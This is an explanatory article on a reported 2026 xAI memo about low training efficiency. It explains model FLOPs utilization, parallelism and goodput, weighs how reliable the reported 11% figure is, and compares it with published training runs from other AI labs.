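# The April 2026 Nicolls memo on xAI's "embarrassingly low" training performance

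## How a large model is trained on many chips, and how the efficiency is measured

In April 2026 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive newly in charge of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's computers was "embarrassingly low". The Information, a technology news site, later reported that it was around 11% of what the chips could do in theory. A large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so this percentage strongly affects how soon a company gets its next model and how much that model costs.

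### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers. The parameters start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly so that the predictions fit real text better. Nearly all of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and most AI companies do it on GPUs, chips that carry out many multiplications at once.

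Each round of adjustment is called a training step. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training from the AI company Hugging Face, divides a step on a single GPU into three parts. The forward pass runs text through the model to produce predictions. The backward pass calculates the gradients, which are how much a slight change in each parameter would change the error. An optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the parameters.

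With thousands of GPUs, the order of events is roughly this:

1. The software divides a batch of text, typically millions of tokens, among the GPUs.
2. Each GPU runs the forward and backward passes on its share.
3. The GPUs exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Each GPU updates the parameters it stores.
5. The next step begins when the slowest GPU has finished.

Waiting for the slowest GPU can waste much of a training job's computing capacity. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 training jobs that ran on a cluster at the Chinese company ByteDance in early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. They simulated how fast each job would have run if comparable operations had all taken the same time. 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than in the simulation, and the worst cases wasted 45% of their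 allotted capacity. Faulty machines explained little of this. More often, the software had given some GPUs more work than others, or a routine memory clean-up had paused one GPU's program while the rest were ready to continue. However, ByteDance had built its network with spare capacity and tuned it carefully, so a site with a worse network could see a different mix of causes.

### Four ways of dividing the work

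In data parallelism, every GPU (or group of GPUs) has a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The copies exchange gradients once per step, and much of that exchange can happen during the backward pass. Memory limits the model's size. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives arithmetic by which training takes at least ten bytes per parameter, so a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of about 9 billion parameters at most. A common variant avoids this limit by storing only a slice of the parameters on each chip and fetching the rest just before use.

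Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Each GPU holds a slice of every layer, computes part of that layer's result, and must combine it with the other GPUs' parts before the calculation can continue. These exchanges happen several times per layer and are hard to overlap with other work. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2022) therefore describes the method as suited to small groups of GPUs with very fast links, such as those inside a single server. Thinner slices also mean smaller matrices, which GPUs multiply less efficiently.

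Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage passes its results to the next, and the backward pass runs in the opposite direction. Little data moves between GPUs, but the later stages are idle at the start of a step and the early ones are idle in the middle. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble, and they shrink it by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. In a simple schedule with four stages and 12 microbatches, each stage is idle for 3 of every 15 time slots, or 20% of the step. With 48 microbatches the idle share falls to about 6%, but the drawback is that each GPU works on smaller pieces.

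Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many layers of such a model contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, which has 256 experts and 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel to their experts and back. This adds two all-to-all exchanges to each layer that has experts.

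Large runs combine these methods. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, lists data, pipeline and tensor parallelism as the methods commonly combined with expert parallelism. A model of 100 billion parameters without experts might, for example, be trained on 10,000 chips as 125 copies, each split into ten pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Each chip would then store about 1.25 billion parameters. A delay can spread through this arrangement along the path that Lin and colleagues describe. One slow GPU holds up the seven others that share its layers, their stage holds up the other nine stages, and the late copy holds up the remaining 124 when the copies exchange gradients.

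### Model FLOPs utilization

The usual measure of training efficiency is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's peak speed is the most FLOP per second it can do in theory at a given numerical precision. Korthikanti and colleagues credit the measure to a 2022 paper by Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues on Google's PaLM model. In its simplest form:

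**MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip)**

The numerator is the amount of arithmetic per second that the model needs to process text at its current rate. The denominator is the amount the chips would do per second if they never paused.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass adds 4 more because it needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs for its own backward pass. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives it in full.

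Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters trains on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and processes 5 million tokens per second. Training then uses 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 5 × 10⁶ tokens per second = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The chips' combined peak is 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the MFU is 30%. At this rate, 20 trillion tokens take 4 million seconds, or about 46 days. At an MFU of 11%, the same chips process about 1.8 million tokens per second and need about 126 days. Finishing in 46 days at that MFU would require about 27,000 chips.

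Numbers of this size are realistic. How To Scale Your Model's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* does the same calculation for the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and gets about 44 days on 8,960 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) at an MFU of 40%.

MFU depends on counting the model's operations correctly, which is harder than the formula suggests. Using total instead of active parameters would turn the 21% that Reflection AI reports for Beam into about 450%. The factor of 6 also leaves out attention, the part of a model that compares each token with earlier ones, and the arithmetic it requires grows with the length of the text. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that attention adds about an eighth to the arithmetic when a model 8,192 numbers wide trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, and doubles the total at around 65,000 tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula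 with an extra term for attention. Reflection AI leaves it out, having found that it made up only about 2% of the arithmetic in Beam's main training run. Two companies could therefore honestly report somewhat different MFUs for the same run.

Mistakes can be much larger than that. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) compared the MFU that training software reported inside NVIDIA with readings from counters on the chips. One mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs had a reported MFU of 54.27%, which made it look like one of the best in the fleet, but the counters showed 25.58%. The model compressed its data to a quarter of the width before sending it to the experts, but the software had counted the experts' work at full width. Correcting the count lowered the MFU to 18.45%.

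### Recomputation, occupancy and goodput

Three other measures are easy to confuse with MFU.

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform for the run, including repeated ones. The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, which take up a lot of memory. *How To Scale Your Model* puts them at 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens in a 64-layer model. Many runs therefore discard most of these results and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Full recomputation repeats the forward pass, so the chips do about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of the 6 the model needs.

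Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation added 30 to 40% to the running time. By storing more results, and storing them more efficiently, they raised the MFU of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 GPUs from 42.1% to 54.2%. At the ratio of 8 to 6, the slower version corresponds to an HFU of about 56%, so its chips did about as many calculations per second as in the faster version, but a quarter of those calculations were repeats.

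Occupancy is the share of chips that have a job assigned to them, regardless of how fast the job runs, so a fully occupied cluster can still be slow. Pedersen and colleagues describe an NVIDIA team that was training a robotics model on 256 GPUs with a debugging option left on in the shared code. The option added checks, over a slow channel, to every exchange between the GPUs. All 256 GPUs were assigned to the job throughout, but their matrix units were idle for most of each step. Turning the option off raised their measured efficiency 2.5 times. The "GPU utilization" reading on many dashboards can mislead in a similar way. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that this reading may stay high while MFU drops, if the chips are waiting for data from memory.

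Low occupancy can also lower a figure labeled MFU. The Information explained low utilization partly by the "bursty" nature of training, in which researchers run an experiment and then stop to study the results before deciding on the next. Idle chips don't affect the MFU of a run, but they lower the figure if it is calculated over all the chips the company owns. A company whose runs reach 22% while half its chips are idle would then get 11%.

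Goodput is the share of time in which a run makes lasting progress. Training software regularly saves the state of a run in a checkpoint. When a chip fails, the whole run typically stops, goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats the steps after it. Reflection AI defines goodput as the time spent on steps that remain part of the final run, divided by the total time. For Beam's main training run, which took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, goodput was 77%. MFU was 21% during steady running and averaged 18% over all executed steps. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives roughly 14% for the whole period, although that includes 1.7 days in which the company used the cluster for something else.

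Google uses the word more broadly. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, rate the company's whole fleet of TPUs by multiplying three fractions:

- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's capacity that goes to jobs which have all their chips at the same moment. It can be lower than occupancy, since a job that needs 1,000 chips and has 990 occupies those 990 and does nothing with them.
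- Runtime goodput is the share of that time which leads to saved progress.
- Program goodput is the time the model's arithmetic would take at peak speed, divided by the time it really takes. This is a close relative of MFU.

These fractions multiply, so several moderate losses together produce a very low figure. The table shows an example with a hypothetical fleet of ten chips over 30 days.

| What happens | Share kept | Share of peak left |
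|---|---|---|
| All ten chips belong to one run for the whole month | 10/10 | 100% |
| Failures, restarts and repeated steps take up 8 of the 30 days | 22/30 | 73% |
| Chips spend half of each step waiting for data or for one another | 1/2 | 37% |
| While calculating, chips reach 40% of peak speed | 2/5 | 15% |
| A quarter of the arithmetic is recomputation | 3/4 | 11% |

An occupancy dashboard for this fleet would show 100%. An engineer who timed only the steps that ran would get an HFU of 20% and an MFU of 15%. Over the whole month, the MFU is 11%. Two of the losses are close to real ones. The goodput of 73% is not far below Beam's 77%, and the quarter lost between HFU and MFU is the share of the chips' computation that full recomputation uses.

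### Where the lost time goes

Communication between chips tends to become a problem as a training run gets larger. The time a chip spends calculating depends on how many tokens it handles per step, while the time it takes to exchange gradients depends on the size of the model and the speed of the network, not on the number of tokens. Below a certain number of tokens per chip, the exchange takes longer than the calculation, and chips have to wait for it. How To Scale Your Model puts this threshold at about 850 tokens for one type of TPU under favourable conditions, so a batch of 40 million tokens can keep around 47,000 chips busy, and adding more chips mostly adds waiting time.

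A bigger batch would fix this and raise the MFU. But past a certain batch size, the gradient is already almost free of noise, and the model learns less from each additional token. A company can therefore improve its MFU and get a worse model for the same money. Costello (2026) warns in *xAI and 10X Training* that managers risk this when they make MFU a target. He writes for Ceramic, which has its own training software to promote, but the textbook's account of batch size is consistent with his warning.

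Calculation inside a chip can also hold up communication between chips. Reflection AI found that a routine for rescaling numbers between layers took up so much of each GPU that the software that exchanges data between GPUs could not run alongside it. Replacing the routine shortened every training step by 10%. Scattering a job at random across a cluster of 512 GPUs can also make it two to three times slower, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

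Memory access is a separate bottleneck, within each chip. A GPU can calculate far faster than it can fetch numbers from its own memory, so it has to use each number many times per fetch, which in practice means processing many tokens together. Costello gives 256 tokens per matrix multiplication as the rough minimum for efficiency. Mixture-of-experts models have trouble reaching that minimum because they divide the tokens among experts. If a GPU handles 2,048 tokens at a time and each expert receives one token in 32, an expert gets 64. Expert parallelism solves this problem by pooling the tokens of many GPUs, but it puts more load on the network.

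*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead from idle pipeline stages at roughly 15 to 25% with four stages, and the overhead from communication in sharded data parallelism at 10 to 15% on 64 GPUs. These are rules of thumb, and the actual overhead varies considerably with the model, the schedule and the network.

Failures and restarts account for the rest. Beam's main run recovered from an interruption 103 times, or about once every five hours. Reflection AI reports that the typical restart took 9.7 minutes to reach its first new step, but the GPUs needed a median of 50 minutes to get back to 95% of their normal MFU. In 19 cases the run crashed again before reaching that level. Much of the lost time was avoidable, since goodput rose to 92.3% in the last 3.4 days of the run, after engineers had adjusted the alarms, the frequency of checkpoints and the detection of faulty hardware.

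## What the memo said and how firmly the 11% figure is known

Almost everything public about the memo comes from two press reports. Business Insider saw the document and quoted a few words from it on 8 April 2026. The Information reported the 11% figure some time before 1 May, citing a person who had seen the data. Nobody has published the memo. Other outlets have since attributed details to it that neither the quoted wording nor the known facts about xAI's chips support.

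### How a Starlink executive came to run xAI

Nicolls had spent his career on radar and satellites. According to The Org's *Michael Nicolls*, a career profile, he has a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Cornell University, worked at the research institute SRI International from 2006 to 2016, and has been at SpaceX since November 2020. Between those two jobs he co-founded LeoLabs, where he was chief technical officer and led the development of radar and tracking systems for space safety, according to the US Office of Space Commerce's *Michael Nicolls*. At SpaceX he became senior vice president for Starlink, the company's satellite internet service. Starlink has launched more than 10,000 satellites, according to MWC Barcelona's *Michael Nicolls*, a conference biography from early 2026.

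None of these biographies mentions work on training AI models. But running Starlink involves a very large network and its software, so parts of the job at xAI would have been familiar.

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Nine days later Musk told staff that he was dividing the company into four areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as the Grok chatbot and its voice version, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. None of the four is devoted to training models in general or to the computers used for it. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reports that a month later, with more of xAI's founders leaving, Musk wrote on X that the company "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations.

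Nicolls took over xAI in April. A person with knowledge of the change told Business Insider that he had become its president, and two organization charts support this. The Information's chart, updated on 7 May, describes him as "now in charge of xAI". The other is a company chart that Bloomberg obtained and Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s Raid* summarizes. Nicolls is one of more than a dozen Musk allies on it, along with SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, who was helping to oversee operations, and its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, who had taken over xAI's books.

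SpaceX was preparing to go public at the time. It listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). xAI's condition therefore mattered to many more investors than before. Benzinga puts xAI's operating loss for the previous year at roughly $6.4 billion.

### What Business Insider reported

Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* mostly covers who would run which teams. Nicolls told staff that xAI was "clearly behind" the competition and was acting to catch up as quickly as possible. He named new heads of the engineering teams, effective immediately, and said the company was working on job titles that better described people's work.

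In one sentence near the end of the list of appointments, Nicolls wrote that the training performance of xAI's computing capacity was "embarrassingly low" and that the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. xAI did not immediately reply to Business Insider's request for comment.

Only the words in quotation marks are certainly Nicolls's. The two months and the word "significantly" are Business Insider's paraphrase, so he may have set a more exact goal. The article doesn't give a percentage, define training performance, or name a rival model that xAI was supposed to match by a certain date.

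Nicolls announced the reorganization the same week the article was published, so the two months ended in early June, a few days before SpaceX's listing. Business Insider doesn't connect the two dates, and the timing may be a coincidence.

Six of the appointments bear directly on training:

| Person | What Nicolls gave them to run | Background, where Business Insider reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Devendra Chaplot | Pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns general patterns from very large datasets | Facebook and Thinking Machines; joined xAI in March 2026 |
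| Aman Madaan | "Model factory and tooling", including infrastructure, data pipelines and training workflows | – |
| Aditya Gupta | Post-training and reinforcement learning, which adapt the model to people's preferences and to practical use | – |
| Daniel Dueri | Compute infrastructure | Director of software engineering at SpaceX |
| Jake Palmer | Physical infrastructure | – |
| Matt Monson | Data | Director of Starlink software at SpaceX |

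Nicolls also appointed separate heads of post-training for Grok's coding model and of training for video and images.

Unlike Musk's February plan, this one treats the computers and the stages of training as separate areas. It shows less clearly what Nicolls thought was wrong. Business Insider links the remark about low performance to the compute team, which suggests that Dueri was meant to fix the problem. But the training stack (the software that divides the work among the chips) can also slow a training run, and Madaan was in charge of "training workflows". If the cause was in the buildings, the power supply or the cabling, Palmer might have been responsible for fixing it.

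### Where the 11% comes from

The Information published the 11% figure in a newsletter article by Stephanie Palazzolo about how hard AI companies find it to use many GPUs at once, with xAI as the main example. Palazzolo wrote that xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) "was around 11% in recent weeks", citing a person who saw the data in an internal memo. She added that Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier.

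The evidence for the 11% figure is weaker than the evidence for the words "embarrassingly low". Business Insider's reporter could quote from the text, but Palazzolo attributes the 11% to one unnamed person's account of a document, and that person may have rounded or misremembered the figure.

It's also a little odd that Business Insider didn't print the number, since an exact percentage would have been the most striking fact in its article. Perhaps the reporter saw it but didn't think general readers would understand it. The data may also have been in an attachment or a different version of the memo. Or there may have been two memos, which Palazzolo or her source took for one. Only Palazzolo's remark in parentheses links Nicolls's phrase to the 11%.

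The two reports fit together well. An MFU of 11% would be embarrassing for a company that trains large models, and a researcher at a rival firm told Palazzolo that it was "appallingly low". This reaction makes Nicolls's choice of words easier to understand, but it doesn't confirm the figure, since the researcher was judging a number already in the story. The source also seems to have used the technical term, MFU, which is more specific than the "utilization" in most rumors about GPUs.

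"Recent weeks" is vague but narrows the period somewhat. The article appeared after Business Insider's and before 1 May, when a three-sentence summary of it, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), was already online. If the data came from the early April memo, they describe March or the first days of April, before the new team heads could change much. In that case, the 11% describes xAI as Nicolls found it. A new manager has some reason to describe the starting point harshly, because any later improvement then looks better. That could have influenced his wording more easily than the measurement.

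Anjney Midha, the founder of the AI infrastructure company AMP, said on the podcast *Latent Space* that GPU utilization at leading labs such as xAI might be below 10%. Huxiu's *都在说缺算力，90% 的AI芯片却被「浪费」了？* (2026), a Chinese article from June about wasted AI chips, repeats his remark without giving a source for the figure. By then The Information's figure had been public for well over a month, so Midha may have been loosely recalling it rather than confirming it independently.

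On balance, a figure of about 11% probably did circulate inside xAI. It is much less certain what exactly the figure measured.

### The target of 50%

Many retellings add that xAI wanted to raise its MFU to 50%, but Business Insider's article contains no such target. Mujtaba mentions it without a source in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, written for the hardware site Wccftech, and says there is no estimated timeframe. Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* does the same. The two reports are unlikely to be independent, because both compare the 11% with 43% at Meta and 46% at Google, convert it into 60,000 GPUs, and end with the same digression about Musk's plans to make his own chips.

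Other versions attribute the 50% target to Nicolls himself. An anonymous essay, *11% Is Not a Bug. It's the Starting Gun*, says he both confirmed the 11% and set the target in the memo. King of Computer Media's *xAI’s Colossus 1 supercomputer was only running at 11% utilization* (2026), a Taiwanese site's article from 7 May, cites The Information for the memo and says the team has "the next few months" to reach 50%. Mujtaba and Machine Heart, by contrast, found no deadline. It looks as if someone combined the 50% target with the two months in Business Insider's article.

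The origin of the 50% target can't be established. It might come from The Information's article, which the retellings cite for the 11%. The summary from 1 May doesn't mention the target, but it is so short that the omission proves little. Neither Mujtaba nor Machine Heart attributes the target to a document or a person. Going from 11% to 50% would mean making training about 4.5 times as fast on the same chips, which is ambitious over any period and very ambitious in two months. Only the vaguer promise, of a significant improvement by early June, has a good source.

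### How the story changed in retelling

The most common mistake was to read MFU, a measure of speed, as the share of chips in use. Mujtaba wrote that xAI was "only able to utilize 11% of the 550,000 GPUs", and the anonymous essay describes half a million chips "sitting idle". The robotics job at NVIDIA ran slowly even though its chips were fully occupied, and in principle every chip at xAI could also have been in use around the clock at an MFU of 11%.

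The Information's article may have encouraged the confusion. It describes an MFU of 100% as "full utilization" and explains low figures mainly by saying that researchers pause between experiments. Such pauses lower occupancy, but they affect MFU only if a company averages it over its whole fleet.

The comparison with 60,000 GPUs has a similar problem. The arithmetic is right, since 11% of 550,000 is 60,500, but it assumes the 60,000 chips run at their full theoretical speed, which doesn't happen in real training. A fairer comparison is with a good real run at an MFU of 40%, where about 137,500 chips would do the same work as The Information's 500,000 chips at 11%. This is still a large loss, but 137,500 is more than twice the number in the headlines.

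The 40% figure also changed. The rival researcher had said that most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get above 40%, but the summary from 1 May gives that level as the "typical" utilization at other labs. PromptZone, a site for AI enthusiasts, compared xAI's 11% with 70–80% for Meta and 90% for Google's chips, about twice the figures Mujtaba gives for the same companies. If PromptZone's figures are real, they must measure something else, such as occupancy.

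Mujtaba's article, Machine Heart's and the anonymous essay also get the hardware wrong. They give 550,000 H100s and H200s, chips from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, while The Information reported around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and didn't break the number down. xAI seems to have had far fewer H100s and H200s at its main site. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks data centers, counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at Colossus 1 in February 2025. This agrees with a July 2025 post by Musk, quoted in TweakTown's *Elon Musk*, that Colossus 1 had 230,000 GPUs, including 30,000 GB200s from the newer Blackwell generation.

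The same post is a likely source of the 550,000 figure. Musk used it for the first batch of Blackwell chips (GB200s and GB300s) at Colossus 2, which were to start going online a few weeks later. Somebody may have combined the number planned for Colossus 2 with the type of chip at the first site. The mistake matters because MFU is measured against peak speed, which is much higher for a Blackwell chip than a Hopper chip. A reader who assumes the chips were all Hoppers will misjudge how much computing xAI was doing at 11%.

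On 6 May xAI announced that it would rent out all of Colossus 1 to its rival Anthropic, and some outlets combined this news with the memo in one story. King of Computer Media applied the 11% to Colossus 1 alone, although The Information had reported it for the whole company. It then said xAI was selling the 89% of its computing power that it wasn't using. But a job that runs at 11% of a chip's peak still occupies the whole chip, so there is no spare 89% to rent out. xAI could hand over Colossus 1 only by giving up its own use of those GPUs. The article also gives inconsistent sizes for the site, first 550,000 GPUs and later a total capacity equivalent to just over 220,000.

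### What is missing

The most important missing source is the full text of the memo, which would show whether it included the 11% figure, whether Nicolls gave a cause for the low performance, and how he would judge an improvement.

It's also unclear which training runs the figure covers. The Information relates it to all of xAI's GPUs, which suggests a company-wide average, but engineers more often calculate MFU for a single run while it is in progress. Any idle chips would have lowered a company-wide average, so the runs themselves would have had a higher MFU than 11%. Idle chips elsewhere wouldn't affect a figure for one large run. An average would also depend on the mix of work. Small experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a long pre-training run, as does reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate a lot of text before it can learn from it. The exact dates matter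 too, because a few weeks of testing new hardware or restarting a run that kept crashing would give a lower figure than a few weeks of steady training.

The numerical precision is also unknown. Nvidia's recent chips can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI rates Colossus 1 at 5.46 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second and equates this with 276,000 H100s, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip. The H100's 16-bit peak is about 10¹⁵. A run with an MFU of 11% against the 8-bit peak would therefore have an MFU of about 22% if the same run were measured against the 16-bit peak.

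If half the chips were idle and xAI also calculated the 11% against the 8-bit peak, the active runs would have reached 44% of the 16-bit peak. That would be a respectable speed, though leaving half of such an expensive fleet idle would still be embarrassing. Counting errors could also make the figure too high or too low. For example, a mixture-of-experts job at NVIDIA appeared to run at 54%, but its actual MFU was 18%.

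As far as is known, xAI has not replied publicly to either report, so it has neither confirmed nor denied the 11% figure. The company could settle most of these questions by publishing, for one training run, the tokens processed per second, the model's active parameter count, the number and type of chips, and the numerical precision assumed for the peak speed.

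## Whether 11% was unusually low

Nicolls, who could see xAI's data, called its training performance "embarrassingly low". The rival researcher quoted in The Information called 11% "appallingly low" compared with the 40% that most competitors struggle to exceed. Costello also says others reach 40% on H100s, with a few close to 50%. By that standard, xAI was getting little more than a quarter of the training its chips could have provided.

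A fleet of 550,000 chips at 11% does the same work as about 151,000 identical chips at 40% (550,000 × 11 ÷ 40 = 151,250), so xAI could have done without the other 399,000. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) estimate that a large cloud company pays about $250,000 for a server with eight H100s and $3.9 million for a rack with 72 GB200s, including storage and networking. That is roughly $31,000 or $54,000 per chip, so the surplus would have cost between $12 billion and $22 billion. With The Information's count of 500,000 chips, the chip counts and the total cost would be about a tenth lower.

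The calculation depends on two doubtful assumptions: that 40% was a realistic level for xAI's models on its chips in spring 2026, and that the 11% and 40% figures measure the same thing.

### The figures for Meta and Google

Mujtaba contrasts xAI with Meta at 43% and Google at 46%, and his headline presents these as rates for the companies' "fleets". He gives no source, but both numbers match published figures for single training runs.

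*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an MFU of 43% for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model on 8,192 H100s, measured against the 16-bit peak. The figure was 41% on about 16,000 H100s, according to Patel and Nishball, and fell to 38% when Meta moved on to texts of 131,072 tokens. Meta used at most 16,000 of its cluster's 24,000 GPUs for this model, so an average over the whole cluster would also depend on how the rest were used.

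The 46% looks like it comes from PaLM, the Google model from the 2022 paper that introduced MFU. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on predicting the performance of AI hardware, cites a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips with an MFU of 46.2% and a hardware FLOPs utilization of 57.8%, which are PaLM's numbers. Mujtaba may have had another source for his pair of figures, but that would be quite a coincidence.

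Llama 3 and PaLM are also dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and Meta and Google trained them on older chips than the Blackwells xAI was installing. The two figures show that a well-run job on thousands of chips can pass 40%, but they don't measure how well Meta or Google used all their chips in 2026.

### How the choice of peak speed changes the result

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good test case because the company published everything needed to calculate the model's MFU. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and 2.664 million hours of chip time for pre-training. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips.

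1. The model needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. The chips worked for 2.664 million × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds in total.
3. Each chip therefore did about 343 trillion useful FLOP per second.

An H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP per second, and its 8-bit peak is about twice that. DeepSeek-V3's MFU is about 35% measured against the 16-bit peak, or 17% against the 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which is a reason to use the lower figure.

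DeepSeek's own figures are higher than either. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 38.94% or 43.73% of the 16-bit peak on 2,048 chips. The lower figure counts only comparisons between a token and earlier ones. The higher figure also counts comparisons with later tokens, which the model doesn't need. The paper gives a speed of 272.8 billion tokens per day, which works out to 342 trillion FLOP per second per chip by the simple formula, almost exactly the speed calculated above. So the same run at the same speed can have an MFU of 17%, 35%, 39% or 44%, depending on how it is calculated.

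These figures also all describe steady running. DeepSeek's total of 2.664 million hours is exactly 14.8 times the 180,000 hours it gives per trillion tokens, which suggests that it multiplied a typical rate by the amount of text and made little or no allowance for interruptions.

Switching to lower-precision arithmetic can reduce MFU while making training faster. Patel and Nishball report that in NVIDIA's tests of Llama 3 405B on up to 2,304 H100s, MFU was about 54% in 16-bit arithmetic and 43% in 8-bit arithmetic, each measured against the hardware's peak at that precision. Training was about 1.6 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

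Some engineers also divide by a speed that chips reach in practice instead of the theoretical peak. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from training data, reports training runs that averaged 558 trillion FLOP per second on each of 128 H100s. That is 56% of the theoretical peak but 70% of the paper's estimate of the fastest achievable matrix multiplication. If xAI used a denominator of this kind, its MFU in the usual sense was below 11%.

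### Mixture-of-experts models and Blackwell chips

Grok-1, which xAI released openly in 2024, was a mixture-of-experts model, and its successors probably are too. A high MFU is harder to reach with such models. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication takes up about 70% of the running time for the large Llama 3 but less than half for DeepSeek-V3. Much of the rest goes into sorting tokens, sending them to their experts, and starting many small operations. Before optimization, the exchanges between experts alone can take up to 60% of the training time.

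Storing many parameters that each token doesn't use also slows training. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit. In early tests, adding experts slowed training even though the useful work per token hardly changed, because the chips still had to store all the experts, combine their gradients and update them.

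The table gives recent results for mixture-of-experts models. NVIDIA and Ai2 publish speeds, which the table converts to percentages of peak. It uses a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for GB200s, from *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), and 2,250 trillion for B300s, the figure Reflection AI uses for its GB300s. Every 8-bit peak is twice the 16-bit one. The ByteDance figures come from *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a paper on the company's training software.

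| Model | Chips | Arithmetic | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's training | 2,048 H800s | Largely 8-bit | 39% | 19% | *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* |
| ByteDance, 352 billion parameters | 240 H800s | 16-bit | 32% | 16% | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| Same model | 1,440 H800s | 16-bit | 28% | 14% | *MegaScale-MoE* |
| DeepSeek-V3, NVIDIA's test | 1,024 H100s | 8-bit | 37% | 19% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
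| Same model | 256 GB200s | 16-bit | 34% | 17% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Same model | 256 GB200s | 8-bit | 42% | 21% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| Ai2, 1.2 trillion parameters | 512 B300s | 8-bit | 38% | 19% | Tao and colleagues |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 GB300s | Mostly 16-bit | 21% | 10.5% | Reflection AI |
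| Beam, reinforcement learning | About 10,500 GB300s | Mostly 16-bit | No figure | No figure | Reflection AI |

NVIDIA's results are close to a best case. Its engineers forced the model to spread tokens evenly among the experts, which doesn't happen by itself in real training, and they reported the best settings they found. They also count about 261 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3, while the simple formula Reflection AI uses gives 222 billion. With that formula, NVIDIA's percentages would be about 15% lower, so 42% would become 36%.

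Beam is probably the best comparison for xAI, since it is a recent mixture-of-experts model trained from start to finish on thousands of Blackwell chips. Its MFU was 21% of the 16-bit peak, about half the 40% that the rival researcher had in mind. Beam was also Reflection AI's first open-weight model, so one might expect a more experienced company to do better. But 21% of the 16-bit peak is 10.5% of the 8-bit peak, so if xAI trained in 16 bits and divided by the 8-bit peak, its 11% would be about the same as Beam's result.

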